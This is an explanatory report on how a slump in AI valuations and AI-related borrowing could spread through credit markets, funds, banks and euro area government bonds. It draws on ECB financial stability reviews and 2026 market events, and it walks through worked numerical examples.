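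AI debt would look more like subprime debt if the borrowing became shorter-term or the loans were repackaged further. A fund that lets small savers withdraw every quarter is less able than a pension fund to hold the same loan for the long term. A CDO made from the weak layers of data-centre securities could lose nearly all its value in an AI slump, whatever its rating. The clearest warning sign would be vehicles that pay for data centres with 90-day commercial paper. A hyperscaler that agreed to buy any of that paper other investors refused would be making the same promise that cost Citigroup $25 billion in 2007.

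## How a fall in AI valuations could spread through credit markets, funds and banks

Most lenders to AI companies can't demand their money back at short notice, but many people who invest through funds can. The ECB's account of how an AI slump might spread therefore runs largely through funds. In his speech, as Morningstar quotes it, Vujčić said that a change of mind about AI could cause "significant valuation losses", then a surge of withdrawals from investment funds, and then forced sales. With the credit market and the banks added, the chain is as follows:

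1. News about AI disappoints, and technology shares fall.
2. Lenders want higher yields on AI debt, and weaker borrowers can't replace loans that fall due.
3. Investors withdraw money from funds that own the shares and the debt.
4. The funds sell what they can, which lowers the prices of unrelated assets.
5. Banks lose money or funding through their dealings with funds and other non-banks.

The chain can stop at any step, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

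### From shares to credit

Technology shares can fall sharply even when investors still expect earnings growth that would be good for most companies. Suppose a company earns €10 a share, and investors expect it to earn €20 in three years and its shares to sell then for 25 times earnings, or €500. If news lowers their earnings forecast to €16 and the multiple they expect to 20, the price they expect falls by 36% to €320, even though they still expect earnings to grow by 60%.

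A fall in share prices is more dangerous when companies have been borrowing heavily. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review, May 2026* examined past growth in share prices and business debt over three-year periods. Strong growth in only one of them was not associated with financial crises, but when both had grown strongly, a crisis followed within two years in 15% of cases.

That record gives only mild cause for alarm about AI. No crisis followed in 85% of cases. US share prices had risen very quickly, but business debt was growing slowly in both the US and the euro area. The ECB used debt figures for 2024, before most of the AI borrowing, but newer figures might not look very different, because US businesses outside finance owe roughly $20 trillion and even $680 billion of new AI debt would raise that total by little more than 3%. AI borrowing is large compared with earlier technology borrowing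 and the bond market, but not compared with total business debt.

Lenders have reason to react quickly to bad news because they gain little from good news. A fund that lends €10 million to each of ten companies at 9% interest earns €9 million a year. If one company fails and the fund recovers 40% of its loan, it loses €6 million, or two thirds of a year's interest. If another company's value rose tenfold, a fund that owned shares in all ten might make up for the failure, but the lender would still earn only 9%. The ECB made this point about private credit to AI companies.

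Higher yields mainly hurt companies that have to borrow again soon. Suppose a developer owns a data centre worth $1 billion, has a $700 million loan falling due, and can borrow 70% of the building's value. If the building keeps its value, a new loan repays the old one. If its value drops to $800 million, the new loan is only $560 million, and the developer must find $140 million elsewhere. If lenders also become more cautious and offer only 60%, the gap is $220 million. The developer could default even though its tenant had paid every month's rent, and the default would give other lenders a reason to check their own loans.

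### What euro area investors own

Euro area investors doubled their holdings of shares between 2015 and 2025, but quadrupled their holdings of US shares. About 70% of the increase in US holdings came from rising valuations and the rest from net purchases. Many savers therefore became heavily exposed to American technology companies without choosing to, because they kept funds whose largest holdings had grown.

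The table shows what the May Review reports for each group. The figures for insurers and pension funds cover all the securities they hold, not just those issued by US technology companies.

| Holder | Size of holdings | How it is exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investment funds | The largest euro area holder of US shares | Directly, on behalf of their investors |
| Insurers | €5.9 trillion of shares, debt securities and fund shares | Directly and through funds |
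| Pension funds | €2.6 trillion of the same kinds of securities | Directly and through funds |
| Households | Fast-growing holdings of fund shares | Often through funds, insurance policies and pensions |

Adding these holdings together would count some of them twice. If a fund owns €100 of Nvidia shares and an insurer owns the fund, both report an asset worth €100. If Nvidia's share price halves, both assets lose €50, but only €50 has been lost in total. With a unit-linked policy, whose value follows that of a fund, the customer bears the loss instead of the insurer. The customer may then spend less, which is one way a fall in American shares could affect the European economy. Some of the loss would also fall outside the euro area, since funds based in Ireland and Luxembourg have many foreign investors.

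Euro area investors also own AI companies' debt, including bonds that technology companies sell in euros. A German pension fund takes no currency risk on these bonds, which makes them easier to sell in Europe and leaves European savers with a larger share of any losses.

Private loans are a smaller exposure, though estimates differ. According to the ECB, private credit, private equity, infrastructure and similar assets made up 4.4% of insurers' assets and 6.6% of pension funds' in the third quarter of 2025. The EU's insurance and pensions authority, EIOPA, found that private credit alone made up 5.8% of insurers' assets in mid-2025, up from 3.9% in 2016. EIOPA's figure for private credit can be higher than the ECB's for the whole category because EIOPA uses confidential data, classifies assets differently and covers a few more countries.

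Movements in the dollar can add to European investors' losses on US shares or reduce them. The dollar's fall in 2025 cost euro area non-banks about €150 billion on their US shares, though rising share prices made up for this. Many insurers and pension funds use derivatives to protect themselves against a weaker dollar. If the dollar rises instead, they have to hand over cash (a margin call), typically within days. A pension fund that had protected €100 million of US shares this way would owe about €5 million after a 5% rise in the dollar. Its shares would be worth more in euros, but that gain wouldn't provide the cash for the margin call. If US shares were falling at the same time, the fund might have to sell some of them to raise the money.

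### Liquidity mismatch

An open-ended fund lets investors take their money out at short notice, often on any working day, but it may not be able to sell the bonds it owns that quickly except at a low price. This is called liquidity mismatch.

Suppose a fund has €95 million of corporate bonds and €5 million in cash, and its investors ask to withdraw 12% of their money. It has to pay out €12 million, so even if it uses all its cash, it must sell €7 million of bonds. A cautious manager who wanted to keep 5% of the fund in cash would sell €11.4 million.

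If the fund can sell only at 3% below the quoted price, it must sell bonds quoted at about €7.2 million to raise €7 million. The remaining investors bear the loss of roughly €220,000, because those who left were paid the old price. This gives investors a reason to leave early, even if they think the bonds are sound.

One fund's sales would hardly affect the market, but a thousand such funds would be selling €7 billion of bonds. If their sales reduce the price of all similar bonds by 3%, the holdings of the first fund's remaining investors fall from €88 million to about €85.1 million. Suppose this loss persuades another 12% to withdraw. The fund has no cash left, so it has to sell €10.2 million of bonds to pay them, almost 50% more than in the first round, in a weaker market.

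The fund may not be able to sell the bonds that caused the trouble. If it holds €20 million of bonds from data-centre developers and nobody wants them, it will sell the bonds of carmakers and electricity companies instead, spreading losses to companies that have nothing to do with AI. If these sales lowered the price of an electricity company's five-year bonds by 3%, their yield would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, and the company would pay about €3.5 million more a year to borrow €500 million at the new rate. The sales would also raise the share of developers' bonds in the fund from 20% to about 23%, which would give the remaining investors another reason to leave.

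Euro area funds hold less cash to meet such withdrawals than they used to. Between early 2020 and early 2026, cash fell from almost 6% of assets to about 4% at bond funds, and from 4% to 2% at equity funds. Equity funds can manage with less because shares in large companies are easy to sell, though their sales still push prices down.

An ECB model based on data from 2002 to 2023 predicts that after a very severe geopolitical shock, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine, investors withdraw 4.3% of their money from corporate bond funds and 3.6% from equity funds within six months. The average bond fund could pay for nearly all of these withdrawals from its cash. A shock of that size therefore wouldn't force much selling if withdrawals were spread evenly over time and across funds.

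In April 2025, when new US tariffs alarmed investors, withdrawals from high-yield bond funds (which lend to riskier companies) exceeded the funds' average cash holdings. The ECB concluded that some funds may have had to sell bonds. In spring 2020, at the start of the pandemic, about 140 funds in the EU and neighbouring countries suspended withdrawals because too many investors wanted their money back or the managers couldn't tell what their assets were worth.

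Investors are particularly likely to withdraw money suddenly from funds that own US technology shares. The ECB compared weekly flows since 2007 and found that investors in these funds reacted more strongly to interest rates, economic news and changes in appetite for risk than investors in broader US or euro area share funds. It couldn't tell whether this was because technology shares are expensive or because the industry's profits rise and fall with the economy. If high prices are the cause, the sensitivity should fade as shares become cheaper in an AI slump, which would limit withdrawals.

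After the invasion of Ukraine, the 2025 tariffs and the outbreak of the war in the Middle East in 2026, funds owned mainly by households lost less money to withdrawals than funds with professional investors. In 2026, unlike in the earlier episodes, insurers and pension funds cut their riskier holdings about as much as investment funds did, even though their long-term obligations allow them to wait and many people expect them to hold on through a crisis.

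### The software scare of early 2026

Part of the ECB's chain of events had already occurred in early 2026, but investors then feared that AI would be so successful that customers could use it to replace many software companies' products. Software shares fell sharply, and bond spreads widened much more for risky IT companies than for companies in general.

The trouble then reached private credit. Many American business development companies had lent heavily to software firms, and their investors asked for their money back. These funds usually have a redemption gate, a limit on how much they pay out in a given period, and in early 2026 requests often exceeded it. If a fund pays out at most 5% a quarter and investors ask for 12%, each gets about 42% of what they asked for and has to wait for the rest.

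The gates meant that the funds didn't have to sell all those loans at once. But an investor who needs cash and can't get it from one fund may withdraw from another, which spreads the pressure. The problem is smaller in the euro area, where 79% of private credit funds were closed-ended at the end of 2024, meaning that investors can't withdraw before a set date. The ECB noted, however, that more funds aimed at ordinary savers now allow withdrawals.

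Many software borrowers were already short of cash. A large share of their loans from business development companies let them pay interest by adding to their debt, as Broadcom's notes allow Anthropic to do. The lender records the interest as income but receives no cash until the borrower can pay, so these loans can look healthy for years.

Bank shares also fell on both sides of the Atlantic from February, especially those of the largest international banks, because investors worried about private credit and about AI's effect on banking. Spreads on bank bonds stayed narrow, however, which suggests that investors expected lower profits but didn't doubt that banks would repay their debts.

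This episode is decent evidence that a shock to technology shares can reach lenders and then funds within a few months. It also suggests that the damage can stop there, since non-banks took their losses without serious disruption. But a disappointment about AI would be somewhat different, because it would help many software companies by removing the threat to their business. Some loans might then become safer at a private credit fund that had lent to both software firms and data centres, but not at one that had lent only to data centres.

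### How banks could be hit

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review, November 2026* (2026) warns that losses could reach banks through their "strong links with non-banks". A bank that has never financed a data centre can still be exposed if it lends to, borrows from or buys protection from a fund that has.

Banks usually secure their loans to non-banks on assets, but this protects them only if they can sell the assets for enough to cover the loan. Suppose a bank lends a fund €80 million against shares worth €100 million. If the shares fall by 15%, they still cover the loan, but with only €5 million to spare, so the bank asks for more collateral. If the fund has none, the bank sells the shares. If other lenders are also selling the shares to protect themselves, and their sales push the price down another 10%, the bank gets €76.5 million and loses €3.5 million.

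Banks could also lose **deposits and short-term loans from non-banks**. A fund normally keeps its cash in a bank, so when it pays its investors, that bank loses the deposit. Euro area banks as a whole owe non-banks more than non-banks owe them, and much of what they owe is due soon. The cash usually stays in the banking system because whoever receives it deposits it too, but it may go to a different bank. The bank that lost the deposit then has to replace it or lend less.

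Banks also borrow from non-banks through repos, in which they sell a security and agree to buy it back shortly afterwards at a slightly higher price. About 10% of these non-bank lenders provide more than 80% of the money, so banks could have trouble if a few of them withdrew. However, banks lend out much of what they borrow through repos, so their net borrowing averages only about a quarter of the gross amount. The ECB thinks the vulnerable banks are the few that depend heavily on such borrowing. A bank that lost this funding might also stop lending to hedge funds, which would then have to sell government bonds and other assets.

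**Credit protection** from non-banks can run out when a bank most needs it. A synthetic risk transfer can let a bank hold less capital against the protected loans. Suppose a bank has €1 billion of loans to ordinary companies and would normally need €100 million of capital, but needs only €40 million because a credit fund has taken on the first losses. Such funds often pay in their money at the start, so the bank is protected until the deal ends. If investors have since lost money on AI and nobody will renew the deal, the bank needs another €60 million of capital. Without it, the bank would have to cut lending by about €600 million, and the companies that lost their loans might have no connection with AI. Box 6 of the November Review covers how much banks rely on such investors.

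Euro area banks are in a good position to withstand the effects of a fall in AI valuations. In 2025 their operating profits were more than four times what they set aside for bad loans, so loan losses could have quadrupled without using up any of their capital. Only 2.2% of loans were non-performing, meaning that borrowers had fallen far behind or were unlikely to repay. Return on equity was close to 10%. The ECB also cited ample liquid assets and capital well above the required minimum.

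These are averages for a good year, and an AI slump that became a recession would reduce profits as well as increase bad loans. The figures on bad loans are also a poor guide to funding, which a bank can lose even if its loans are sound. Still, given these figures, it is hard to see how an AI slump could bankrupt many euro area banks through direct losses. EconoTimes reports that the ECB considered some non-banks more vulnerable, partly because protections against system-wide risks were less developed for them.

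### The ECB's stress tests

A stress test estimates how much firms would lose if certain bad things happened. Two stress tests in the May Review, one of the fund industry and one of private credit, help in judging how an AI slump might spread.

The test of the fund industry simulated European banks and insurers, and investment funds around the world. It started from the adverse scenario of the EU's 2025 bank stress test, a deep recession caused by geopolitical conflict. The model first calculated how much the scenario reduced the value of each firm's assets and how much outside investors withdrew from funds as a result. Firms short of cash then withdrew their own money from funds, the funds sold assets, and prices fell again.

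The ECB ran the model with and without two tools that limit the damage from withdrawals. One was a gate that capped each fund's payouts at 2% of its assets at a time. The other was a levy that made departing investors pay the cost of the sales they caused, up to 2% of what they withdrew.

The gates mainly shifted withdrawals from bond funds, which are smaller and harder to sell out of, to large equity funds. They reduced total withdrawals by less than 0.05% of the fund industry's assets. Both the gates and the levy reduced losses at the worst-hit funds, the levy more so, but neither had a significant effect on banks' capital.

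The last result means only that the tools didn't harm banks by cutting them off from their money. The recession may still have harmed them. The model also leaves out an important part of real panics, because its investors withdraw only when they need cash. Real investors may rush to leave before a gate closes, and a gate at one fund may frighten investors in others. A 2% gate is also stricter than funds normally choose. In a 2015 international survey, funds with gates typically set them between 5% and 25%.

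The test of private credit is more relevant to AI because private credit funds also lend to data centres. Banks' direct losses in the test were small, but the ECB found that insurers and pension funds could face larger second-round losses if the trouble spread to shares, high-yield bonds and leveraged loans (loans to companies that already have a lot of debt).

It makes sense that the second round would be worse for insurers and pension funds, because they own far more ordinary securities than private loans. An insurer with 5.8% of its assets in private credit would lose about 0.6% of its assets if those loans lost a tenth of their value. If it had 60% of its assets in shares and bonds, a fall of only 5% in their value would lose it 3%. Across the euro area, every 1% fall in the value of the securities in the table would cost insurers €59 billion and pension funds €26 billion, before they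 passed any losses on to customers.

Most insurers could probably bear a moderate loss. The median insurer had more than twice the required capital. Pension funds had benefited from higher long-term interest rates, which reduce the present value of the pensions they have promised. But an insurer can be solvent and still short of cash when a margin call arrives, and it would then sell assets in the same falling market as the funds.

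### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Falling share prices in autumn 2026 partly tested this chain. By 5 November the Nasdaq Composite was about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip shares fell further, losing a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

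Lenders may also have become more cautious, since spreads on hyperscalers' bonds had widened by the time of the November Review. But the widening began well before the sell-off, and large bond sales had contributed to it, so it doesn't show that falling share prices caused lenders to pull back.

The best-known companies could still raise money, as Anthropic did with its IPO during the sell-off. That is weaker evidence that developers with loans falling due could refinance, because their lenders would probably be the first to pull back.

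Evidence of forced sales by funds is weaker still. Vujčić, speaking on 16 November, eleven days after the Nasdaq's sharp fall, said a surge in withdrawals could happen. The Review, whose market data run to 10 November, referred only to "recent volatility" and still described banks as strongly placed. The ECB would probably have used different words if euro area funds had already been selling in a panic. However, a heading in its chapter on funds mentions "redemption pressures", so some investors may have been withdrawing money.

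On this evidence, the sell-off confirmed the first step of the chain and perhaps the start of the second. The 12% fall in the Nasdaq didn't visibly set off the rest of the chain, which is mildly reassuring. But the fall was small compared with that of 2000–2002, and investors had large gains from earlier years to cushion it. Private credit would also react more slowly than the stock market, because many of its funds accept withdrawal requests only once a quarter. Most funds would not report requests from the last months of 2026 until early 2027.

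## AI borrowing and government bonds

There are two reasons to consider AI and government debt together, as the ECB did. First, many of the same investors own both, so large losses on AI could push them to sell government bonds too. A fund or insurer that needs cash quickly often sells government bonds first, because they have more buyers than almost anything else it owns. Second, AI companies and governments borrow from the same savers. If AI companies take more of the money, governments may have to offer higher interest to get the rest.

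These problems would mostly come at different times. Competition for savings is strongest during the boom, while AI companies are selling a lot of bonds. Forced sales would come after the boom, when those companies would probably be borrowing much less. According to Colliander, Vujčić nevertheless warned that trouble in AI, government debt and non-banks could happen at the same time.

### Big tech's bonds in euro

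A reverse Yankee is a bond that an American company sells in a foreign currency. Companies sell them to find new lenders, borrow more cheaply or match their costs in that currency. In the ECB's blog post of 31 August 2026, Vaz Cruz and three colleagues examined euro bonds from the five big hyperscalers: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. About €40 billion of these bonds were outstanding, close to 10% of all the bonds the five had issued.

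That was only a little over 1% of the main euro corporate bond indices. But American big tech companies accounted for almost 10% of the new euro bonds that non-financial companies sold in 2026, so their share of the total will continue to rise if they keep borrowing at this rate. Amazon and Alphabet were the year's largest issuers in that market, and one of Amazon's sales was the largest in the market's history.

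Pension funds and insurers were keen buyers. In the year to March 2026, hyperscalers' bonds made up 15% of the increase in euro area investors' holdings of euro corporate bonds. A pension fund that has to pay pensions in 2050 wants safe bonds that run for decades, and European companies sell few of them. Most European companies are rated between BBB and A, whereas hyperscalers are often rated AA− or better and borrow for longer.

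This also makes hyperscalers' bonds unusually close substitutes for government bonds. In autumn 2025, the rating agencies Fitch and S&P lowered France's rating to A+, one step below AA−. On their scales, Alphabet and Microsoft therefore rank as safer borrowers than France.

Box 4 of the November Review, *Big tech's growing presence in the euro-denominated bond market* (Vaz Cruz, 2026), covers the implications for investors. One concern in the August post is concentration. A European saver may already own Amazon shares through an index fund and now also depend on Amazon's bonds for a pension. But the bonds also add some diversification, because technology companies' weight in euro bond indices is about a third of their weight in comparable American ones.

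### Has AI borrowing raised governments' costs?

Suppose an insurer with no new money to invest buys €100 million of Alphabet's bonds. It has to sell €100 million of something else. If it sells Dutch government bonds, their price falls slightly and the Netherlands pays a little more interest on its next bond. Economists call this crowding out. It doesn't happen if Alphabet attracts money that would otherwise have stayed outside the euro bond market.

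Vaz Cruz and colleagues describe three ways in which hyperscalers could raise other borrowers' costs:

- A large supply of bonds may exhaust investors' appetite, so that hyperscalers and companies with similar ratings have to offer higher yields. Investors who expect even more bonds later may hold out for better terms now.
- Investors with limited room in their portfolios may sell other bonds to buy the hyperscalers'.
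- As hyperscalers gain weight in bond indices, funds that copy the indices have to buy more of their bonds and hold less of everyone else's.

To see whether this was happening, the post compared hyperscalers' euro bonds with those of other companies, using data up to 20 August 2026 and information from market participants. One measure was the cover ratio, which is investors' orders divided by the amount of bonds on sale. Hyperscalers' ratios were high until mid-2026 and then began to fall, while those of euro area companies stayed high.

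Credit spreads showed a similar pattern. Hyperscalers' spreads rose when they announced more investment or more bonds, while other companies' spreads remained stable. Some European companies reportedly avoided selling bonds on the same days as hyperscalers, a minor inconvenience.

This is fairly good evidence that hyperscalers had not crowded out other companies, but much weaker evidence about governments. The post reports no measurement of the effect on government yields, only that no spillover was "evident" in the euro area. The spreads it compares are also measured against a market interest rate, so they would not have changed if AI borrowing had raised all long-term rates equally. Governments have most reason to fear that kind of general rise. In the US, according to the post, demand for long-term AI funding has reportedly contributed to a rise in long-term real yields (yields after inflation).

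A rough calculation suggests that the euro bonds have a tiny effect on government yields. ECB economists estimated in 2019 that the bank's purchases of about €2.6 trillion of bonds had lowered ten-year yields by roughly one percentage point. If new bonds raise yields in the same proportion, €40 billion of them would add about 0.015 points. Government yields often move by more than that in a day, so the effect would be too small to detect. Even €400 billion would add only about 0.15 points.

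The calculation leaves out the much larger sums that AI companies borrow in dollars. If that borrowing pushes up US yields, a German pension fund, for example, may buy US bonds instead of European ones, and European governments will have to offer higher yields to keep such investors.

### Lagarde's answer and Vujčić's question

In the letter of 6 November to two members of the European Parliament, Lagarde (2026) wrote that ECB analysis had found small, temporary effects on similar companies' bonds but "no significant impact on government bond yields". The letter cites only the August blog post for this, so "significant" should not be read as the result of a statistical test. The post's data also end before the sharp rise in French yields that autumn.

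Lagarde added that euro area investors had absorbed the new bonds smoothly while also increasing their holdings of government bonds. This is evidence against simple crowding out, since those investors were evidently not, on balance, selling government bonds to buy Amazon's. They might still have bought more government bonds, or accepted lower yields on them, if Amazon had not issued its bonds.

Ten days later, Vujčić said the AI boom's financing needs raised questions about competition for capital, including whether AI debt "could put upward pressure on financing costs or crowd out other investment", according to Morningstar.

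The two statements don't conflict, because Lagarde was describing the effect of hyperscalers' euro bonds so far, while Vujčić was asking about the future effect of the whole AI boom. In her letter, Lagarde also acknowledged that AI investment and government borrowing are increasing competition for funding, and called the effect of future AI bonds on yields uncertain. The Review took the same position two days after the speech. According to CFi.CN, it warned that American technology companies' bonds could crowd out governments and other companies, but found no clear sign of this yet.

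The letter differs in emphasis from much of the coverage of the ECB's warning. Lagarde expected an AI shock to reach the euro area mainly through falling share prices and market contagion, because the area's exposure to AI debt "remains low for now". She thought sound public finances were the best protection for governments, because they would let them absorb higher borrowing costs without sudden spending cuts or tax rises.

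### Government debt in late 2026

Euro area governments were already paying much more to borrow. Long-term yields had reached their highest in two decades and were likely to rise further, according to Xinhua's account of the Review. The ECB attributed the rise to inflation fuelled by higher energy prices and to growing worries about public finances. Morningstar dates the sharp rise in yields to the start of the war between the US and Iran.

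Demand from some large buyers had also fallen. In a study published with its May Review, the ECB (2026) named lower demand from central banks and a reform of Dutch pensions among the reasons why long-term yields had risen more than short-term ones. Governments were also borrowing more in response to geopolitical uncertainty. According to Colliander, Vujčić saw a further risk that big Japanese investors might sell euro area government bonds if yields in Japan rose. The ECB listed AI borrowing as something that might push yields up later, but not as a reason for the rise so far.

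When yields rise, long bonds lose the most value. If a bond pays 4% a year and the market yield rises to 5%, a ten-year bond loses about 8% of its value and a 30-year bond about 15%. The ECB found that euro area non-banks own more than half of long-dated euro area government bonds. Many of them are insurers and pension funds. Higher yields also reduce the present value of their obligations, so the loss harms them less than it would a bond fund.

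France was under the most pressure. Its ten-year yield passed 5% in October for the first time since 2002, as Euronews' *French government 10-year bond yield tops 5% for first time since 2002* (2026) reported. The gap between French and German yields reached a 15-year high the next day, according to BNN Bloomberg's *French debt risk premium reaches euro zone sovereign crisis levels* (2026).

The table combines these reports with figures from EconoTimes' *French Bond Premium Over Germany Reaches 167 Basis Points Before ECB Decision* (2026) and 每日经济新闻's *法国10年期国债风险溢价降至130个基点，为两个月来首次* (2026), a Chinese news flash. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

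| Date in 2026 | French ten-year yield | Gap over Germany, in percentage points | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB's September meeting | | 0.92 | EconoTimes |
| 21 October | Above 5% | | Euronews |
| 23–26 October | 5.05% | 1.67 | EconoTimes |
| Highest level reported | | 1.75 | CFi.CN |
| 2 December | | 1.30 | 每日经济新闻 |

CFi.CN's article of 19 November gives no date for the 1.75-point gap. The figure was probably the peak rather than that day's level, because Hedgeweek's *ECB warns hedge funds could amplify European sovereign debt volatility* reported the same day that the gap had narrowed since October.

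France sells roughly €300 billion of bonds a year. If the gap stayed 0.75 points wider, as it was in late October, and German yields didn't change, a year's new bonds would cost France about €2.3 billion more in annual interest. After five such years, the extra cost would be more than €11 billion a year.

There is little sign that AI caused this. Competition from AI companies should raise all governments' yields, including Germany's, but the gap between French and German yields widened. BNN Bloomberg attributes this to street protests and doubt about France's ability to repair its public finances. CFi.CN also mentions uncertainty before the presidential election in April 2027. Euronews' *French bonds rally as David Lisnard gains in presidential polls* (2026) reports that French bonds rose in early December as a pro-business candidate gained support. An opinion poll wouldn't have this effect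 if American data centres were the main problem.

Some traders and analysts wondered whether the ECB would have to buy French bonds. In 2022 it created a tool for buying a country's bonds when their yields rise in a disorderly way that the country's finances don't justify. According to CFi.CN, the Review found no reason to use it, since markets were working normally and the average gap between euro area countries' yields was low compared with earlier crises. It would also be hard to argue that investors' worries were unrelated to France's finances.

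An AI slump could still make the budget problem worse. Hedgeweek reports that Vujčić warned a large fall in AI shares could reduce consumption in Europe by about one percentage point. Colliander cites an ECB estimate that euro area households have about €440 billion exposed to American technology shares. If households spent less, governments would collect less sales tax, pay more in unemployment benefits, and have to sell more bonds to cover the difference.

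### How hedge funds could pass on a shock

Hedge funds, which invest for professional investors and wealthy people, have become important buyers of government bonds. They often buy the bonds with borrowed money, using them as collateral in repos, the short-term loans that banks also use. The borrowing makes the funds sensitive to small losses.

Suppose a fund owns €100 million of government bonds, of which €10 million is its own money and €90 million is borrowed. Its leverage, the ratio of its assets to its own money, is 10. If the bonds lose 2% of their value, they are worth €98 million, but the fund still owes €90 million, so its own money shrinks to €8 million. Its leverage is now above 12. To get back to 10, it can keep only €80 million of bonds and must sell €18 million. In general:

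amount sold = loss × (leverage − 1)

A ten-year bond loses 2% of its value when its yield rises by about a quarter of a percentage point. If other funds are in the same position, their sales raise yields further and cause more losses.

Leverage can be much higher than 10. The ECB put it at roughly 25 for some trades, according to Hedgeweek's *ECB flags hedge fund leverage as potential threat to European bond market*. By the formula, a 2% loss would force a fund with that leverage and €100 million of bonds to sell €48 million of them.

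Funds with very high leverage are usually hedged, so falling bond prices are less dangerous to them than their leverage alone suggests. In a basis trade, a fund buys a bond and sells a future, a contract to deliver such a bond later at a price fixed today. If bond prices fall, the fund loses on the bond but gains about as much on the future. It earns only the small difference between the two prices, perhaps €100,000 on €100 million of bonds. If the fund put in €4 million of its own money, that is a return of 2.5%.

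A hedged fund may still have to sell bonds if its lenders become more cautious. Suppose they have been lending €96 for every €100 of bonds and cut this to €94. The fund's €4 million now supports only about €67 million of bonds, so it has to sell a third of its bonds even though it has lost nothing.

An AI slump could start these sales if a fund owns AI shares as well as government bonds. For example, a fund might have €1 billion of its own money and €10 billion of assets, including €300 million of AI shares. If the shares fall 30%, the fund loses €90 million and has to sell €810 million of assets to restore its leverage. It would probably sell mostly government bonds, even though they have nothing to do with AI, because it can sell them quickly and cheaply.

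*The footprint of hedge funds in euro area sovereign bond markets* (Schmidt, 2026), Box 7 of the Review, is about the funds that use repos in this market. According to Hedgeweek, the ECB's overall view is that hedge funds help governments by absorbing new debt and making bonds easier to trade, but their rapid exit could raise yields sharply even if a country's finances hadn't changed. Vujčić pointed out that five large firms account for a substantial share of trading.

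Hedge funds now do more than half of the trading in Europe's roughly $13 trillion government bond market, up from 30% in 2020, according to ECB estimates in Hedgeweek's *European bond market turmoil places hedge funds under scrutiny*. The increase may have ended some time ago, because the share had already reached 56% in 2023, up from 26% in 2018, according to data from the trading platform Tradeweb summarised in Finadium's *ECB blog*. These figures measure trading rather than ownership, so a hedge fund that buys and sells the same bond ten times in a year adds far more to the total than an insurer that buys it once and keeps it.

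Hedgeweek cites Bank of France figures showing that French debt made up about €100 billion of the €250 billion of euro area government bonds pledged in repos. These figures presumably cover only hedge funds, since the whole repo market is much larger. In early October, the gap between French and German yields had its largest two-day rise since the euro debt crisis. Investors said hedge funds might have worsened the fall in French bonds by selling quickly. A strategist at the Swiss bank Pictet thought this could explain why the fall was so severe without "a real catalyst".

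The evidence for this is mostly circumstantial, as the hedge fund industry's lobby group pointed out. If lenders had been forcing funds to sell, the repo market should have shown signs of strain, but French short-term funding stayed largely stable, according to Hedgeweek's *French repo market remains stable despite hedge fund bond sell-off*. Some investors, including the insurer Standard Life, bought French bonds because they had become cheap. Hedge funds may well have sped up the fall, but the spiral in the example above didn't develop.

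A moderate rise in borrowing costs might not start one either. *Elastic cash inelastic repo* (Knab, 2026) reports that a 10% rise in repo costs reduced hedge funds' borrowing by only 1% in the German market. However, a fund that can afford slightly higher borrowing costs may still have to sell if it suffers a large loss or its lender asks for more collateral.

### When investors buy government bonds for safety

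A fall in AI shares could also help governments. Many investors who sell shares buy government bonds instead, which raises bond prices and lowers yields. After the dotcom bubble burst, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from more than 6% in early 2000 to less than 4% in autumn 2002. The end of an AI boom would also remove some competition for savings and some of the demand that is pushing up prices, giving central banks more room to cut interest rates.

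Inflation can prevent government bonds from rising when shares fall. In 2022, both fell heavily because central banks were raising rates to bring inflation down. Euro area inflation was 3.8% in September 2026, according to EconoTimes, well above the ECB's 2% target. If energy prices kept inflation there, the ECB would find it hard to cut rates even if AI shares were falling.

Government bond prices can also fall when investors need cash immediately. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, funds and foreign central banks sold even US government bonds, until the Federal Reserve bought huge amounts of them. Highly leveraged hedge funds were among the sellers.

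Investors may also doubt the American government itself. Its bonds and the dollar both fell during the tariff scare of April 2025, although investors normally buy them in a crisis. The ECB then examined in its November 2025 Review whether both had lost some of their appeal as safe assets.

In the euro area, a flight to safety would probably help Germany most. During the debt crisis of 2010–2012, investors bought German bonds and sold Italian and Spanish ones. France could still pay less to borrow even if the gap between its yields and Germany's widened. If German yields fell by 0.6 percentage points and the gap widened by 0.4, French yields would fall by 0.2 points. French yields would rise only if the gap widened by more than German yields fell, which is most likely if investors were already worried about France's budget or leveraged funds had to sell.

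The fall in technology shares in autumn 2026 didn't drive investors out of French government bonds. The sell-off in those bonds began in early October, before the worst of the fall in AI shares, and the gap between French and German yields narrowed in November while chip shares were still losing value.

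## The safeguards the ECB asked for

Many of the ECB's worries concern funds, but Vujčić wants funds to play a larger part in the European economy. According to Morningstar, his main message was that Europe should raise more money through markets but needs "stronger systemwide safeguards" as non-banks grow.

European companies rely heavily on banks, which are badly suited to financing startups because lenders gain little when a company succeeds. According to Morningstar, policymakers see a shortage of money for risky new businesses as a key reason Europe hasn't commercialised new technology on the scale of the US and China. Meanwhile, EU households keep about €10 trillion in bank deposits.

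The EU plans to move some of these savings into companies through its savings and investments union. The ECB supports the plan, including deeper share markets and more integrated supervision, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Vice-President Vujčić Ties Market Finance Push to Stronger Safeguards* (2026). But the plan would put more savings into funds that might have to sell in a panic, and the ECB acknowledged in its May 2026 Review that integrated markets can spread trouble across borders more easily.

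Vujčić's proposals for funds are older than his warning about AI debt. The Eurosystem (2024), made up of the ECB and the euro countries' national central banks, sent similar ideas to the European Commission in November 2024. A task force developed them in the ECB's *Strengthening the macroprudential lens in the regulation of non-bank financial intermediation* (2026), published in May. Macroprudential rules protect the financial system as a whole rather than single firms. The central banks didn't design these proposals for the AI boom, but the boom has made them more urgent.

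### Withdrawal terms that match a fund's assets

Vujčić said investment funds should let investors withdraw only about as fast as the funds can sell what they own. A fund that owns shares in large companies could still pay out daily, while a corporate bond fund might require notice. In an earlier example, a fund had to sell €7 million of bonds at once and accept 3% less than the quoted price. With 20 working days' notice, it could sell €350,000 a day and would probably get a better price.

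Notice periods also reduce the advantage of leaving first. An investor who gives notice normally receives the price at the end of the period, and so shares in any fall before then. However, nervous investors may give notice early as a precaution.

Under EU rules that were due to take effect in April 2026, managers of open-ended funds must choose at least two tools for handling withdrawals, such as gates, notice periods or a levy on departing investors. But the manager usually decides when to use them, and has a duty to the fund's own investors, not to other owners of similar bonds. The ECB therefore wants authorities to be able to act in advance, for example by requiring longer notice periods for a whole group of funds. This would need a change in EU law.

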